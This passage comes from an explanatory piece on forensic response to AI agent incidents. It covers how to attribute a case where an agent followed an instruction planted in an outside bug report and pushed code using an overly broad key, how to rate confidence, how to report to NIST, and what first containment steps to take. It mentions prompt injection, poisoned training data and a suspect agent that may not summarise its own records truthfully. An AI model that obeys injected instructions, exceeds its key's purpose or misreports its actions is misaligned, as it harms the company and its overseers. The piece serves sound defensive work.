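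A single label is therefore often not enough, and it is more useful to record where the direction came from, what allowed the action and who needs to fix each part. An entry for the repository alert might read: "Instruction in an outside bug report; model followed it in 12 of 20 replays; key allowed pushes to any account." The security team could then deal with the bug report, the model provider with the model's behavior and the administrator with the key's permissions.

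Investigators can also rate their confidence in each part separately. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, the report rates the poisoned training data as a high-confidence finding and the route through the firm's systems as medium-confidence. This is better than one overall rating, which could make a guess about motive look as certain as a logged transfer.

Official categories may still require investigators to name a main cause. If NIST adopts the split it is considering between cybersecurity incidents and other AI failures, a prompt injection that exposes a dangerous tendency could count as both. Under the federal practices, as summarised by National Law Review, voluntary reports should explain the unsanctioned actions as well as any system compromise, so they could cover such cases.

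### First steps when the cause is unknown

All these tests take time, and the company has to act before it has the results. Several steps make sense whether the cause is an outsider, an insider, the AI or a fault:

1. **Preserve the records and the model version.** Evidence that disappears soonest should come first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put the memory of the AI chips at the top of their order, but current tools can rarely recover it. The agent's full context is a more realistic priority, followed by the computer's working memory, logs, stored documents and the agent's memory. The company should also ask the provider at once to identify and preserve the exact model version.

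2. **Revoke credentials.** This includes every key the agent could have read during the session, as well as the one it used. Replacement keys should not go to the same agent or to anyone under suspicion. Investigators should record which keys they revoked and when, so that later failed logins make sense.

3. **Stop related runs.** Because the cause is unknown, "related" has to cover sessions that share the same outside content, user, settings or model. If stopping every session with the same model would halt essential work, the company can keep some running without access to private code or outside accounts. Where possible, it should pause a session and copy its state before ending it.

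4. **Keep the suspect person and the agent away from the evidence.** Investigators should work from read-only copies in an account that neither can reach. A suspected administrator should lose the power to change logs, without any announcement that the person is guilty. The suspect agent should not summarise its own records, and another copy of the same model is a poor substitute. Anyone rebuilding the system should first save the old environment, because a clean installation could erase the setting or memory entry that caused the incident.

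The company should also ask the code-hosting site to lock the unknown account and preserve its records. If the account belongs to a thief, locking it may limit the damage, and the records may help identify the owner. If someone mistyped a name, the site may be able to remove the code before anyone reads it.
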